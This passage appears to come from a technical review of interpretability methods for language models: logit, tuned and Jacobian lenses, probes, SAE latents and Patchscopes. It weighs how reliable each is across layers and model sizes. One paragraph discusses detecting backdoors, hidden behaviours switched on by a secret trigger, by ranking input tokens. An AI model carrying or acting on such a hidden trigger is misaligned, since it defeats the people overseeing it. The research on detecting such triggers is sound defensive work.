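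In one example, Claude continued a passage and broke the line at about the right column. No number tokens appeared near the top of the J-lens readout anywhere in the prompt. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at every position, and the line break stayed where it was. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, it answered "46", and number tokens appeared at 20 positions. The same swap changed this answer to "65", and it changed Claude's answer from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of the count. The pattern held across eleven passages.

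The model breaks the line correctly in all three cases, so it clearly represents the count in each. It seems to use the number-token directions only when it has to report the count or use it for something else. The swap provides evidence only by elimination, because it doesn't identify the directions that control the line break. But the J-lens includes average effects through later layers, so the count's absence from its readout is harder to dismiss than its absence from a raw projection onto W_U.

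A count direction needn't promote the newline token either. After 46 characters, a line break makes sense if the width is 50, but not if it is 80. Later layers have to combine the count with the width, and probably with the length of the next word, before they can raise the newline's score. Projecting the count direction alone onto the output vocabulary might therefore show neither numbers nor newlines.

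Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result for language. They showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This comparison is less convincing than the line-break experiment, which applied the swap at every position. Here the researchers made the swap only in the question, so the model could still attend to the Spanish text and could have copied the language from it.

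### Directions that track inputs and directions that drive outputs

SAE latents show the same division between recognising something and producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly track patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. They score each latent for both roles and find that few score highly on both.

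Researchers often choose a latent for steering by looking at the texts that activate it. But a latent that activates on French text may be useful for detecting French without being useful for making the model write it. Arad and colleagues found that steering worked much better after they removed latents with low output scores.

A readable vocabulary projection is more relevant to a direction's output role, since it describes the direction's direct effect on the logits. It would be a poor test of whether a latent that tracks inputs is a feature. Later layers might use such a latent to detect the end of a quotation or the subject of a sentence, then write the results along other directions.

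Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE latents with their J-lens vectors and found that only a small fraction of the latents had writing vectors that aligned with these word directions. The rest were mostly involved in syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

### How much of the model's activity is word-aligned?

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to measure how much of an activation the word directions account for. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Most of their evidence comes from these Anthropic models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, but they have released code for applying the method to open models.

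The researchers define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, usually allowing no more than 25 vectors. The limit is essential because, with enough tokens and no restrictions on the weights, almost any direction could count as word-aligned. The free choice of φ weakened the theorem for the same reason.

In the middle layers, a typical activation contained about 25 J-lens vectors at levels above a random control. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of an activation therefore lies outside the J-space, though we can't infer from a component's size whether the model uses it.

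Gurnee and colleagues built directions for concepts without using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder so they could compare the effects of the two parts. In one experiment, they asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it, and they obtained a direction for each item by averaging and subtracting activations. The part inside the J-space typically held 6% to 7% of the variance.

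A second experiment used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. The researchers calculated a direction for each intermediate concept from the average activation on prompts that implied it. These directions were in effect mean-difference probes, and 10% to 15% of their variance was inside the J-space.

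| What the researchers swapped | Success when naming an item | Success on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens' J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept direction inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success in the naming experiment meant that the new item reached the model's top five outputs. On the two-step questions, the answer implied by the new concept had to come first. The word-aligned part of each direction was small but had most of the causal effect in both experiments, so a part's size was a poor guide to its causal importance.

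But the remainder alone changed the model's answer on 28% of the two-step questions, and holding the relevant J-space values fixed reduced this to 6%. Later layers probably used the remainder to reconstruct the concept in the J-space. By this report's definition, at least some of the remainder is therefore functional, even though it influences the answer through word-aligned directions in later layers.

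The network's weights may explain how such a small component can have such large effects. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the block amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the writing vectors of individual neurons about as much as random directions. Because they tested each direction without the rest of a normal activation, the results only roughly indicate what happens when the model runs.

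### Suppressing the word-aligned directions

If every feature had to align with a word, suppressing the J-space should damage almost everything the model does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's top ten next-token predictions, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer.

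With the J-space suppressed, Claude could still write fluently. Even when the researchers suppressed it over the widest range of layers, Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to multi-step questions, where accuracy fell almost to zero. It did worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without suppression. Suppression hurt its performance on mathematical word problems less when it could write out its reasoning, perhaps because it could store intermediate results in the text.

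The division between abilities that survive and those that don't isn't clear-cut. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Yet performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below Haiku's level. Producing an answer may depend more on these directions than recognising it among several options does.

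Another difficulty is choosing a fair comparison. As a control, the researchers removed random directions, but these usually carry little of any particular activation. Removing ten equally active directions outside the J-space would be more informative. If multi-step reasoning survived that, the case that the J-space has a special role would be stronger.

The concepts in these experiments may also favour word-aligned directions. Gurnee and colleagues chose intermediates with single-token names, which the J-lens could detect. "Prompt injection" appears in the lens as two separate tokens, and some concepts may be spread over many. In another experiment, the researchers applied the same concept swap to several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst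 for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the number tokens.

These results give us reason to expect a readable direction when a model holds a nameable concept so that it can report it or use it in a further step. "Spider" is such a concept, because the model might have to say it and several later computations might use it. We have much less reason to expect a readable direction for the number of characters on a line or the importance of a reasoning step. The importance probes' unreadable projections would be more surprising if the probes had found something the model reports when asked.

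## How reliable is the logit lens across layers, model families and sizes?

The logit lens can return unrelated tokens even for a direction that represents what the model is about to output. Training fits the unembedding matrix W_U only to the last layer's activations, so applying it to layer 10 of a 40-layer model assumes that both layers use roughly the same directions for the same purposes. That assumption holds fairly well in some models but fails at most layers of others. We can't conclude much from an unreadable token list for a probe direction until we know how well the lens works at that layer of that model.

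### Drift between layers

A direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next unless some block changes it. Suppose layer 10 stores a concept along (1, 0), while the matching token's row of W_U is (0, 1). If a later block reads the first entry and adds (−1, 1), the concept moves to (0, 1). The model then predicts the token correctly, but the logit lens gives that token a logit of zero at layer 10.

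The change can also build up slowly. If every layer turned a direction by 3 degrees, the direction would be almost identical in neighbouring layers (a cosine of 0.999), but after 30 layers it would be at right angles to the original.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) looked for drift across the layers of Pythia 12B, the largest model in EleutherAI's open Pythia suite. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer and measured how similar the matrices were. Two activation entries introduced at layer 4 had such large variance that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices changed smoothly with depth and were less similar the further apart the layers were. In several models, the covariance also changed sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for the logit lens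 because W_U is fitted to that layer.

A change in covariance doesn't prove that any particular concept has moved, but a second experiment comes closer to showing this. In a method they call the tuned lens, the researchers trained an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) for each layer to translate its activations into a form the final normalisation and W_U can read. They then used one layer's map on another layer's activations. The maps transferred well between nearby layers and worse where the covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), so the covariance measurements do seem to track how much translation a layer needs.

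The same paper reports that deleting any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely worsened its predictions, which fits the picture of gradual change. But the logit lens at layer 10 skips all the later layers at once, and their small changes can add up to a large one.

### Bias towards particular tokens

The lens can also favour the same tokens whatever the text. Suppose every activation at layer 10 has a 10 in its first entry, and a later block always subtracts it. The 10 carries no information about the text, but if some token's row in W_U has 0.5 in that position, the lens adds 5 to that token's score (ignoring normalisation). The token may then top the lens's ranking for every text.

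Belrose's group measured the logit lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the average of the model's final predictions. A lens can be wrong on individual texts and still score well on this measure if its errors average out. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an earlier EleutherAI model, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The lens therefore gave tokens 16 to 32 times less probability than the model did, on a geometric average weighted by the model's probabilities. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia differ from those of Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

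Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't interpret the lens's successive outputs as a belief that the model updates as it processes the text. Nobody should be able to predict which way a rational belief will move, but someone who knew which tokens the lens favoured could bet against them at every layer and win on average.

For our question, drift matters more than this kind of bias because drift doesn't cancel out. A constant that every activation shares cancels out of a mean difference. A probe's weight vector doesn't contain it either, because the probe can adjust for it with b.

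### Middle layers and late layers

In several recent models, the lens gives little useful information until the second half of the network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested it on three groups of 16-layer OLMo models fine-tuned to have known traits, scoring it by the total probability it gave to tokens relevant to the trait. At layer 7, every variant scored at or below the noise floor (estimated by comparing judges) in every condition but one. The exception was the MilitarySubmarine group when the researchers applied the lens to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and even that score was about a tenth of those at layers 14 and 15.

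When the logit lens shows information only at late layers, the model may not have computed it earlier, or it may have computed it in a form that can't be decoded with W_U. The second explanation is more likely for these models. The study also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and they performed well at both layers 7 and 14. Steering the ItalianFood models worked considerably better at the middle layer than later. So layer 7 held usable information about the traits in at least some of the models, although the lens showed almost nothing there.

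Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues' *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares open models from the Llama and Qwen families on yes-or-no questions about a passage. At each layer, the researchers used the lens to calculate how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, then checked whether pairs of models leaned the same way on the same questions. Averaged over ten pairs, agreement was low in the early layers and rose, again, about halfway through. When they repeated the comparison with 256 contrasts between random tokens, such as "fun" against "new", agreement fell with depth. The late-layer agreement on answers is therefore probably not a general property of late-layer readings. The control doesn't show whether the early disagreement comes from the models or from the lens.

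Even in a model family where the logit lens often works, it can misjudge the layer at which a model settles on its answer. Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top guess stopped changing. They expected it to need more layers for questions it had learned later in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation between layers needed and how late a question was learned was positive on all eleven tasks. With the logit lens, it was positive on nine, often about as strong and on three tasks stronger, but it was −0.10 on one task and −0.34 on another. The logit lens result on that last task would imply that the model settles sooner on questions it learned later.

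### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

*interpreting GPT* found that GPT-2's activations, read through the logit lens, almost never looked like the input. After one layer, the lens's output was already closer to the final prediction than to the token the model had just read. Belrose and colleagues found the opposite in BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and in the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half the layers, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token.

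The first known failure of the logit lens was on GPT-Neo. In 2021 nostalgebraist extended the original post with a notebook covering more models, and found that the lens extracted almost nothing useful from this one. A modified lens, which runs the last transformer layer before applying W_U, helped somewhat. But in Belrose and colleagues' example from the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, even the modified lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

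Tied embeddings can't explain why GPT-2 differs from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, because all four use a single matrix as both W_E and W_U. Tying might still make an echo possible in a model whose activations retain the input token's embedding for more layers, since multiplying such an activation by the same matrix gives that token a high score.

Normalisation is another possible cause. Some transformers normalise the vector before each block, and others do so after adding the block's output, which repeatedly rescales the stream itself. The lens suits the first design, and Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their tests because it uses the second. But the models on which they report failures also use the first design, so this difference doesn't explain those failures. Normalisation could still contribute in other ways. Chlenski and colleagues found that when they deleted part of a prompt,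 the change in scale at the last layer affected the answer 6% to 16% as much as the direct change did. That effect is fairly small, but they measured it in Llama and Qwen models, not GPT-Neo, and the result doesn't cover middle layers.

Outlier entries could make normalisation distort the lens's scores more. Suppose one entry of an activation is 100 and all the others together have length 10. After normalisation, the ordinary entries are about ten times smaller than they would be without the outlier, and the scores depend mostly on the W_U weights at the outlier's position. If a later layer removes the outlier, the final prediction doesn't have this distortion. Belrose and colleagues describe this problem and show that such entries exist, but their detailed measurements are from Pythia, not from the models on which the lens does worst.

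Researchers have directly tested repairs to the lens. Keeping the last layer helped for GPT-Neo, which suggests that this layer does an unusual amount of translation. On the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens whether or not the researchers kept the last layer, so that layer can't be the whole problem. The tuned lens also gave sensible predictions from the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so the information was there in a form that an affine map could recover. This result doesn't show how much constants, outliers or drift each contributed to the problem, because the map corrects for all of them together.

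It is still unclear why training produced readable middle layers in GPT-2 and unreadable ones in GPT-Neo. Properly testing the effect of weight tying or normalisation would require training two models that differ only in that respect, which none of these studies did.

### Does the lens improve with size?

The 2021 notebook covers models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but they come from different families, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo and CTRL. Comparing a small GPT-2 with a large GPT-Neo would mostly measure the difference between the families. Size and family are also hard to separate in the known failures, because the OPT model that Belrose and colleagues single out is the smallest of its family.

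Their Pythia results are a better basis for comparison because all the Pythia models share the same data and codebase. The researchers also include GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI trained in nearly the same way. The logit lens predicted the next token worse than the tuned lens at every size. The researchers also say that the logit lens varied more than the tuned lens between independently trained models. This makes a trend with size hard to establish, because models of different sizes come from separate training runs, which could produce a difference on their own. A convincing comparison would need several runs at each size.

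Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives the coordinates more opportunities to drift. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the lens to study whether Llama-2 models pass through English when they work in other languages. It covered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Finding the same pattern in all three models wouldn't show that the lens was equally accurate in each.

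Testing the logit lens on three Pythia models, with repeated training runs, would separate the effect of width from that of depth, at least over this small range. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, but the larger one is twice as wide, meaning that its activations have twice as many entries. The one-billion-parameter model is as wide as the 1.4-billion one but has only 16 layers.

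In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the answer token's W_U direction from activations in Qwen2.5 models and in versions of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then counted how often the answer switched between right and wrong. The rates they list for three benchmarks and four layers average about 8% for Qwen2.5 and 14% for the distilled model at 7 billion parameters, and 10% and 19% at 32 billion. (The averages in the paper's text differ somewhat but are also similar at the two sizes.) So token directions don't seem to lose their influence in the larger models.

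This evidence is weak, however. The researchers tested only 20 problems per benchmark at the larger size. They also tried several strengths and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. The highest strength, 10, turns a component of 1 into −9 instead of just removing it. In one case the model's output became repeated fragments of the answer, which looks as much like a disrupted model as a changed answer.

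Studies of larger models don't isolate the effect of size either. *LatentLens* (2026) tested a new method for interpreting activations at image positions in six models that accept both images and text, with up to 72 billion parameters. The new method beat the logit lens on average in all six. The new method's results were less consistent across layers in the larger models. They also differed widely between families. On average, 78% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-72B, but only 33% to 35% were in two other models about half that size.

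Belrose and colleagues tested fixed directions, which are what a probe gives us. They projected the weights of a small Pythia model onto the vocabulary and found that the resulting token lists were more coherent than chance. In preliminary experiments with larger models, both the logit lens and the tuned lens appeared to perform poorly. They give no figures for the larger models, so this is only a reason not to assume that success in a small model will carry over.

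### Larger models have better probes

Probe accuracy is much more clearly related to model size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the matching false statement has "United States Marine Corps" instead. They define probe error as 1 − AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5.

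Most of their detailed results are for a probe that reads every layer at every token. On the truth task with a million labels, its error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). A power law fits these results well:

E(N) = 0.15 N^−0.22

N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. The factor is 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Gemma-4, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.93 for Ministral-3, so the benefit of size depends a lot on the family. The error of an ordinary linear probe on the last token of one layer also followed a power law in each family.

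Larger models need fewer labels as well. Wu and Wei describe the error with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where B is a constant for each family. The second term is the distance that the probe still has to cover. When they fitted each Qwen2.5 model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed 240.

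Wu and Wei didn't test whether directions also become easier to read as probes improve, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. As the two-entry example showed, a probe can become more accurate by cancelling more noise while its raw projection becomes less readable. A larger model gives a probe more activation entries to cancel noise with, and more labels can bring the probe's weights closer to the best noise-cancelling solution. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter model might therefore be far more accurate than one on a small model and project to an even less meaningful list.

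### Agreement with other methods

Researchers sometimes defend the logit lens by showing that other methods give the same results. Li and colleagues used it to estimate when a reasoning model settles on its answer. After each written step, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer token a probability above 0.3. They compared the results with those from Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model's output reveal what the activation contains.

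Over 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers and 74.7% at the last layer. The lens almost never found an answer when Patchscopes didn't, so Li and colleagues describe it as a conservative estimator. But at the middle layers, only Patchscopes found the answer in every disagreement. A lens that never detected an answer would produce the same pattern, since it would agree with Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes found nothing and disagree otherwise. To rule this out, we would need to know how often both methods found the answer.

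That worry is realistic. In 12 of the 14 configurations the paper counts for Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability happened in the last 13% of the layers. There may have been very little for the lens to detect at middle layers.

Disagreement at the last layer needs another explanation, because there the lens reproduces the model's next-token prediction. The likely reason is that an activation can contain the answer before the model writes it. In one such example from the paper, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. One step later, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1.00.

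Agreement with a tuned lens was much higher, between 99.2% and 100% in four combinations of model and benchmark, all with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li's group trained the tuned lens's maps on only 30 problems. Belrose and colleagues start their maps from the identity, which leaves an activation unchanged. If Li's group did the same, their maps may have stayed close to the logit lens. The comparison also covers only whether one known answer counts as settled. Two lenses can agree on that almost every time and still give very different lists of top tokens, so the high agreement doesn't show whether we can trust the list for a probe direction.

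### How token lists mislead readers

A token's score for a unit direction d, u_t·d, depends on the length of the token's unembedding row u_t as well as its angle to d. If one token's row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.10 with d, and another's has length 2.5 and a cosine of 0.05, the second token ranks higher (0.125 against 0.10) although it is less aligned with d. Tokens with long rows therefore tend to appear near the top or bottom of many lists. Ranking by cosine avoids this but doesn't show how much d changes each logit, so both rankings are worth checking.

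Frequent tokens can also dominate a lens's output, particularly if the lens is trained. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B on passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. The paper interprets these as the model's early statistical guesses. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, and when an activation contains little information about the next token, the best match is close to the average prediction, which favours frequent tokens. A lens could therefore output "the" even if the model had made no guess. With the plain lens on GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense such as "Garland" about as often as they gave sensible guesses without context, so the frequency pattern may not apply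 there.

Random directions can produce lists with real themes. Related tokens often have similar rows in W_U, so if "037" happens to score highly, "944" probably will too. The three-digit numbers in one of the lists from the importance probes might appear together for this reason alone. Reading many lists also makes a false positive more likely. A 24-layer model gives 48 lists if we read both ends of each projection. If a meaningless list looks meaningful to a reader one time in twenty, and the lists are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 48 will.

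Belrose and colleagues avoided relying on a reader's eye by scoring each list automatically. They measured how similar its tokens were to each other according to a separate set of word vectors. They then scored weights that they had randomly shuffled. For the neurons of a Pythia model with 125 million parameters, the average scores were:

| Vectors projected | Lens | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
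|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' reading vectors | Logit lens | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Neurons' writing vectors | Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Neurons' reading vectors | Tuned lens | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Neurons' writing vectors | Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 |

Shuffled weights under the tuned lens scored higher than real weights under the logit lens. The tuned lens makes almost everything look more coherent, so without the last column it would seem to make the neurons about twice as interpretable. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Most directions from the attention heads scored no higher than random directions, and a minority with much higher scores raised the average.

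Reading vectors scored slightly higher than writing vectors under the logit lens, even though W_U is in principle a better match for writing vectors. But the automatic score only measures whether the tokens resemble each other, so a list of unrelated three-digit numbers could score well.

### Baselines for a probe's token list

The simplest baseline is a set of random directions, and what counts as a high cosine depends on the model's width. If the rows of W_U pointed evenly in all directions, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 entries per activation, and about 0.05 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1. A cosine of 0.10 between a probe direction and the token "great" could therefore easily arise by chance in the small model but would be hard to explain by chance in the large one. Real rows cluster, so a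 researcher should project a few thousand random directions instead of relying on these estimates.

Random directions are too easy a comparison for a trained probe, because its weights favour directions in which the activations vary little. A fairer comparison is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe with the same penalty, and project the new weights onto the vocabulary. The new probe has the same activations and the same tendency to favour low-variance directions, but its labels no longer track the property. For a mean difference, the equivalent is to divide the texts into two groups at random and subtract the averages. Repeating either procedure many times shows how coherent a list of tokens can look by chance. Chance results are often better than people expect. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled their data on which sentences mattered to each model, the measured agreement was still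 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If people judge the lists, they shouldn't know which ones are real. A researcher could show a rater 20 pairs, each with one list from a real probe and one from a shuffled probe, and ask which list has more to do with important reasoning steps. This is better than asking whether a list "looks meaningful", because a rater can find a theme unrelated to the probe's property. A rater who was guessing would get 15 or more pairs right only about 2% of the time. When the researcher can say in advance which tokens to expect, she can measure their ranks instead of using a rater.

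All of these baselines test whether a readable list could be an accident. An unreadable list needs a different control, a direction that ought to be readable. The researcher could compute a direction at the same layer of the same model for something with an obvious token, such as a country the model is about to name, and project it in the same way. If that list is nonsense too, the lens doesn't work at that layer, and we can't learn anything about the probe from its list. If the country appears clearly and the importance direction still gives "aea" and "cko", then importance more likely has no matching token, or has one that noise-cancelling weights have hidden.

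## Can corrected lenses make an unreadable direction readable?

When the logit lens can't show even a country that the model is about to name, a researcher can try the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Both insert a matrix before W_U to translate the middle layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to match the model's predictions, but they calculate the J-lens's matrix from the later layers, so a readable list of tokens means something different for each lens.

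### The tuned lens

The logit lens treats everything that the remaining layers would add to the stream as zero. To correct the resulting bias towards particular tokens, Belrose and colleagues replaced the zero with a constant vector b_ℓ, learned separately for each layer. They dealt with drift by adding a learned matrix A_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training needs no labels. At each position in ordinary text, the model's final layer gives every token t a probability p_t, and the lens gives it a probability q_t. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

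KL(p‖q) = Σ p_t log(p_t / q_t)

This is zero only when the lens reproduces the model's prediction exactly. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, a lens does not score better by fitting facts about the text that the model has missed. The researchers kept W_U fixed and trained each map on about 65 million tokens.

Besides predicting the next token better, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and still worked after the model was fine-tuned. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. As a causal check, the researchers found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to influence the model's output unusually strongly too.

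Adding a direction d to an activation h_ℓ changes A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ by A_ℓ d, because the constant b_ℓ cancels. The lens's projection of d is therefore W_U A_ℓ d.

The tuned lens is in effect a set of probes, one per token, so it can exploit correlations as any probe can. Suppose layer 10 contains a direction that tracks whether the text is a recipe, and no later layer uses it. "Butter" is more common in recipes, so training could lead the lens to map the recipe direction to "butter". The lens's list of top tokens for that direction would then look sensible even though the model never uses the direction.

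In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the output instead of that step. So they consider it less useful than even the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

A trained map can also hide a real change of coordinates. If a direction gives nonsense through the logit lens and "butter" through the tuned lens, the model may have stored the concept in different coordinates at layer 10, or the map may have supplied the association. The tuned lens gives the same list of tokens in both cases, so the list can't distinguish them. Belrose and colleagues' causal check covers the directions that most affect the lens's output, which may not include an arbitrary probe direction.

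### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we nudge one entry of a layer 10 activation by a tiny amount and record how much each entry of the final vector changes per unit of nudge. Repeating this for every entry of the activation gives a square matrix called the Jacobian. Software can calculate it without nudging anything, by working backwards from the final layer.

The Jacobian differs from text to text because the model isn't linear. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts resembling pretraining text, over the positions t where the nudge occurs, and over the positions t′ (the same one or later) where it has an effect:

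J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the recipe example, no later block uses the direction, so J_ℓ leaves it essentially unchanged and the two lenses return the same list. The direction's correlation with "butter" can't by itself add the word to that list.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that each prompt requires one forward pass and as many backward passes as the activation has entries, though the computation is done only once per model. They also point out that the released code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have atypical statistics.

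The J-lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The lens also has only one vector per vocabulary token, so in its basic form it can't read out a concept that takes several tokens to write.

Another problem is that averaging can hide a direction's effect. If a direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The direction for "D3 is yours" in Othello-GPT probably behaves this way. The J-lens also measures only the effect of tiny changes. These hardly affect a neuron that is firmly off, so J_ℓ leaves out whatever the neuron would write if a larger change switched it on.

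The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers of the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens still gives interpretable tokens. But the researchers call the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and say it shows much of the same structure, though less reliably.

### Putting a probe through the lens

J_ℓ converts a change in an activation into the change it typically causes in the final vector. A probe's raw weights don't describe a change that activations normally undergo, so J_ℓ w has no clear meaning. The pattern C w does describe such a change. With the J-lens, the covariance formula for a probe's score becomes

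Cov(u_t·J_ℓ h, w·h) = u_t·(J_ℓ C w)

As before, u_t is token t's row of W_U, and the formula ignores normalisation. Projecting J_ℓ C w therefore gives the same information about J-lens scores that projecting the pattern gives about logit lens scores. A researcher who already has a difference between two averages can multiply it by J_ℓ directly.

The two-entry example shows why a probe may need both corrections. The classes differ by (1, 0), and the best probe weights are (5.26, −4.74). Suppose the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) at the last layer. The concept token's row of W_U is (0, 1), and an unrelated token's row is (1.2, 0).

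| Lens and vector | Concept token | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, raw weights | −4.74 | 6.32 |
| Logit lens, pattern | 0 | 1.20 |
| J-lens, raw weights | 5.26 | 5.68 |
| J-lens, pattern | 1 | 0 |

The concept token comes first only in the last row. A researcher who applied a J-lens to the raw weights and still got nonsense would have corrected only one of the two errors.

A researcher can also approximate the direction as a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, which are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. Gradient pursuit does this by picking the vector that best matches the direction, fitting a non-negative weight, then picking the vector that best matches what remains, and so on. A ranking of tokens might list "recommendation", "recommendations" and "Recommendations" together, but the decomposition tends to pick only one of them because the others would then add little to the approximation.

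The decomposition treats J-lens vectors as components of a writing vector, although they are reading vectors, whose dot products with an activation give token scores. The tokens it chooses can therefore change with the units of the activation entries, so they describe the direction but don't prove what the model built it from.

### Patchscopes and reading the input side

Patchscopes uses the model's own layers to translate an activation, rather than a separate matrix. A researcher might write a prompt such as "cat: cat, river: river, x:" and replace the activation at "x" with the one she wants to read. If the model continues with "Paris", that suggests the activation encoded Paris. The continuation can be several tokens long, so this method isn't limited to single-token concepts.

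A direction is harder to insert than an activation because it has no natural length. The researcher can scale it to the length of a typical activation or add it to the activation already at "x". She should try several strengths, because the model continues the prompt's pattern if the direction is too weak and may be disrupted if it is too strong. The model will produce some text whatever she inserts, so she must also compare the results with those from random directions of the same length. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method that applies Patchscopes to fixed directions, which are average differences between two models' activations.

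All these methods read what a direction promotes in the model's output. A researcher can also find which tokens activate the direction by running each vocabulary token through the model up to the probed layer and ranking the tokens by the probe's score. The raw probe weights are the right vector for this. Query Lens, a method from 2026, examines both what activates an SAE latent and what the latent promotes.

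Petrowitsch and colleagues tried an input-side reading on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They ranked every token by how strongly its internal representation matched the directions that fine-tuning had taught the model to read. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in control models that had seen the trigger in training and learned to answer normally. Like a probe's high-scoring inputs, this reading can show only what the model has learned to detect.

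### Persona directions in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) made the closest thing to a clean comparison of the two lenses on fixed directions, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They studied the direction that separates how the model Qwen3-32B normally answers as an assistant from how it answers when playing a role, such as an alien or a hacker. In each of 31 languages, they averaged the activations on ordinary answers to 50 questions and subtracted the average on role-playing answers to the same questions. These directions are mean differences, so they contain no noise-cancelling weights, and any gain in readability must come from the lens.

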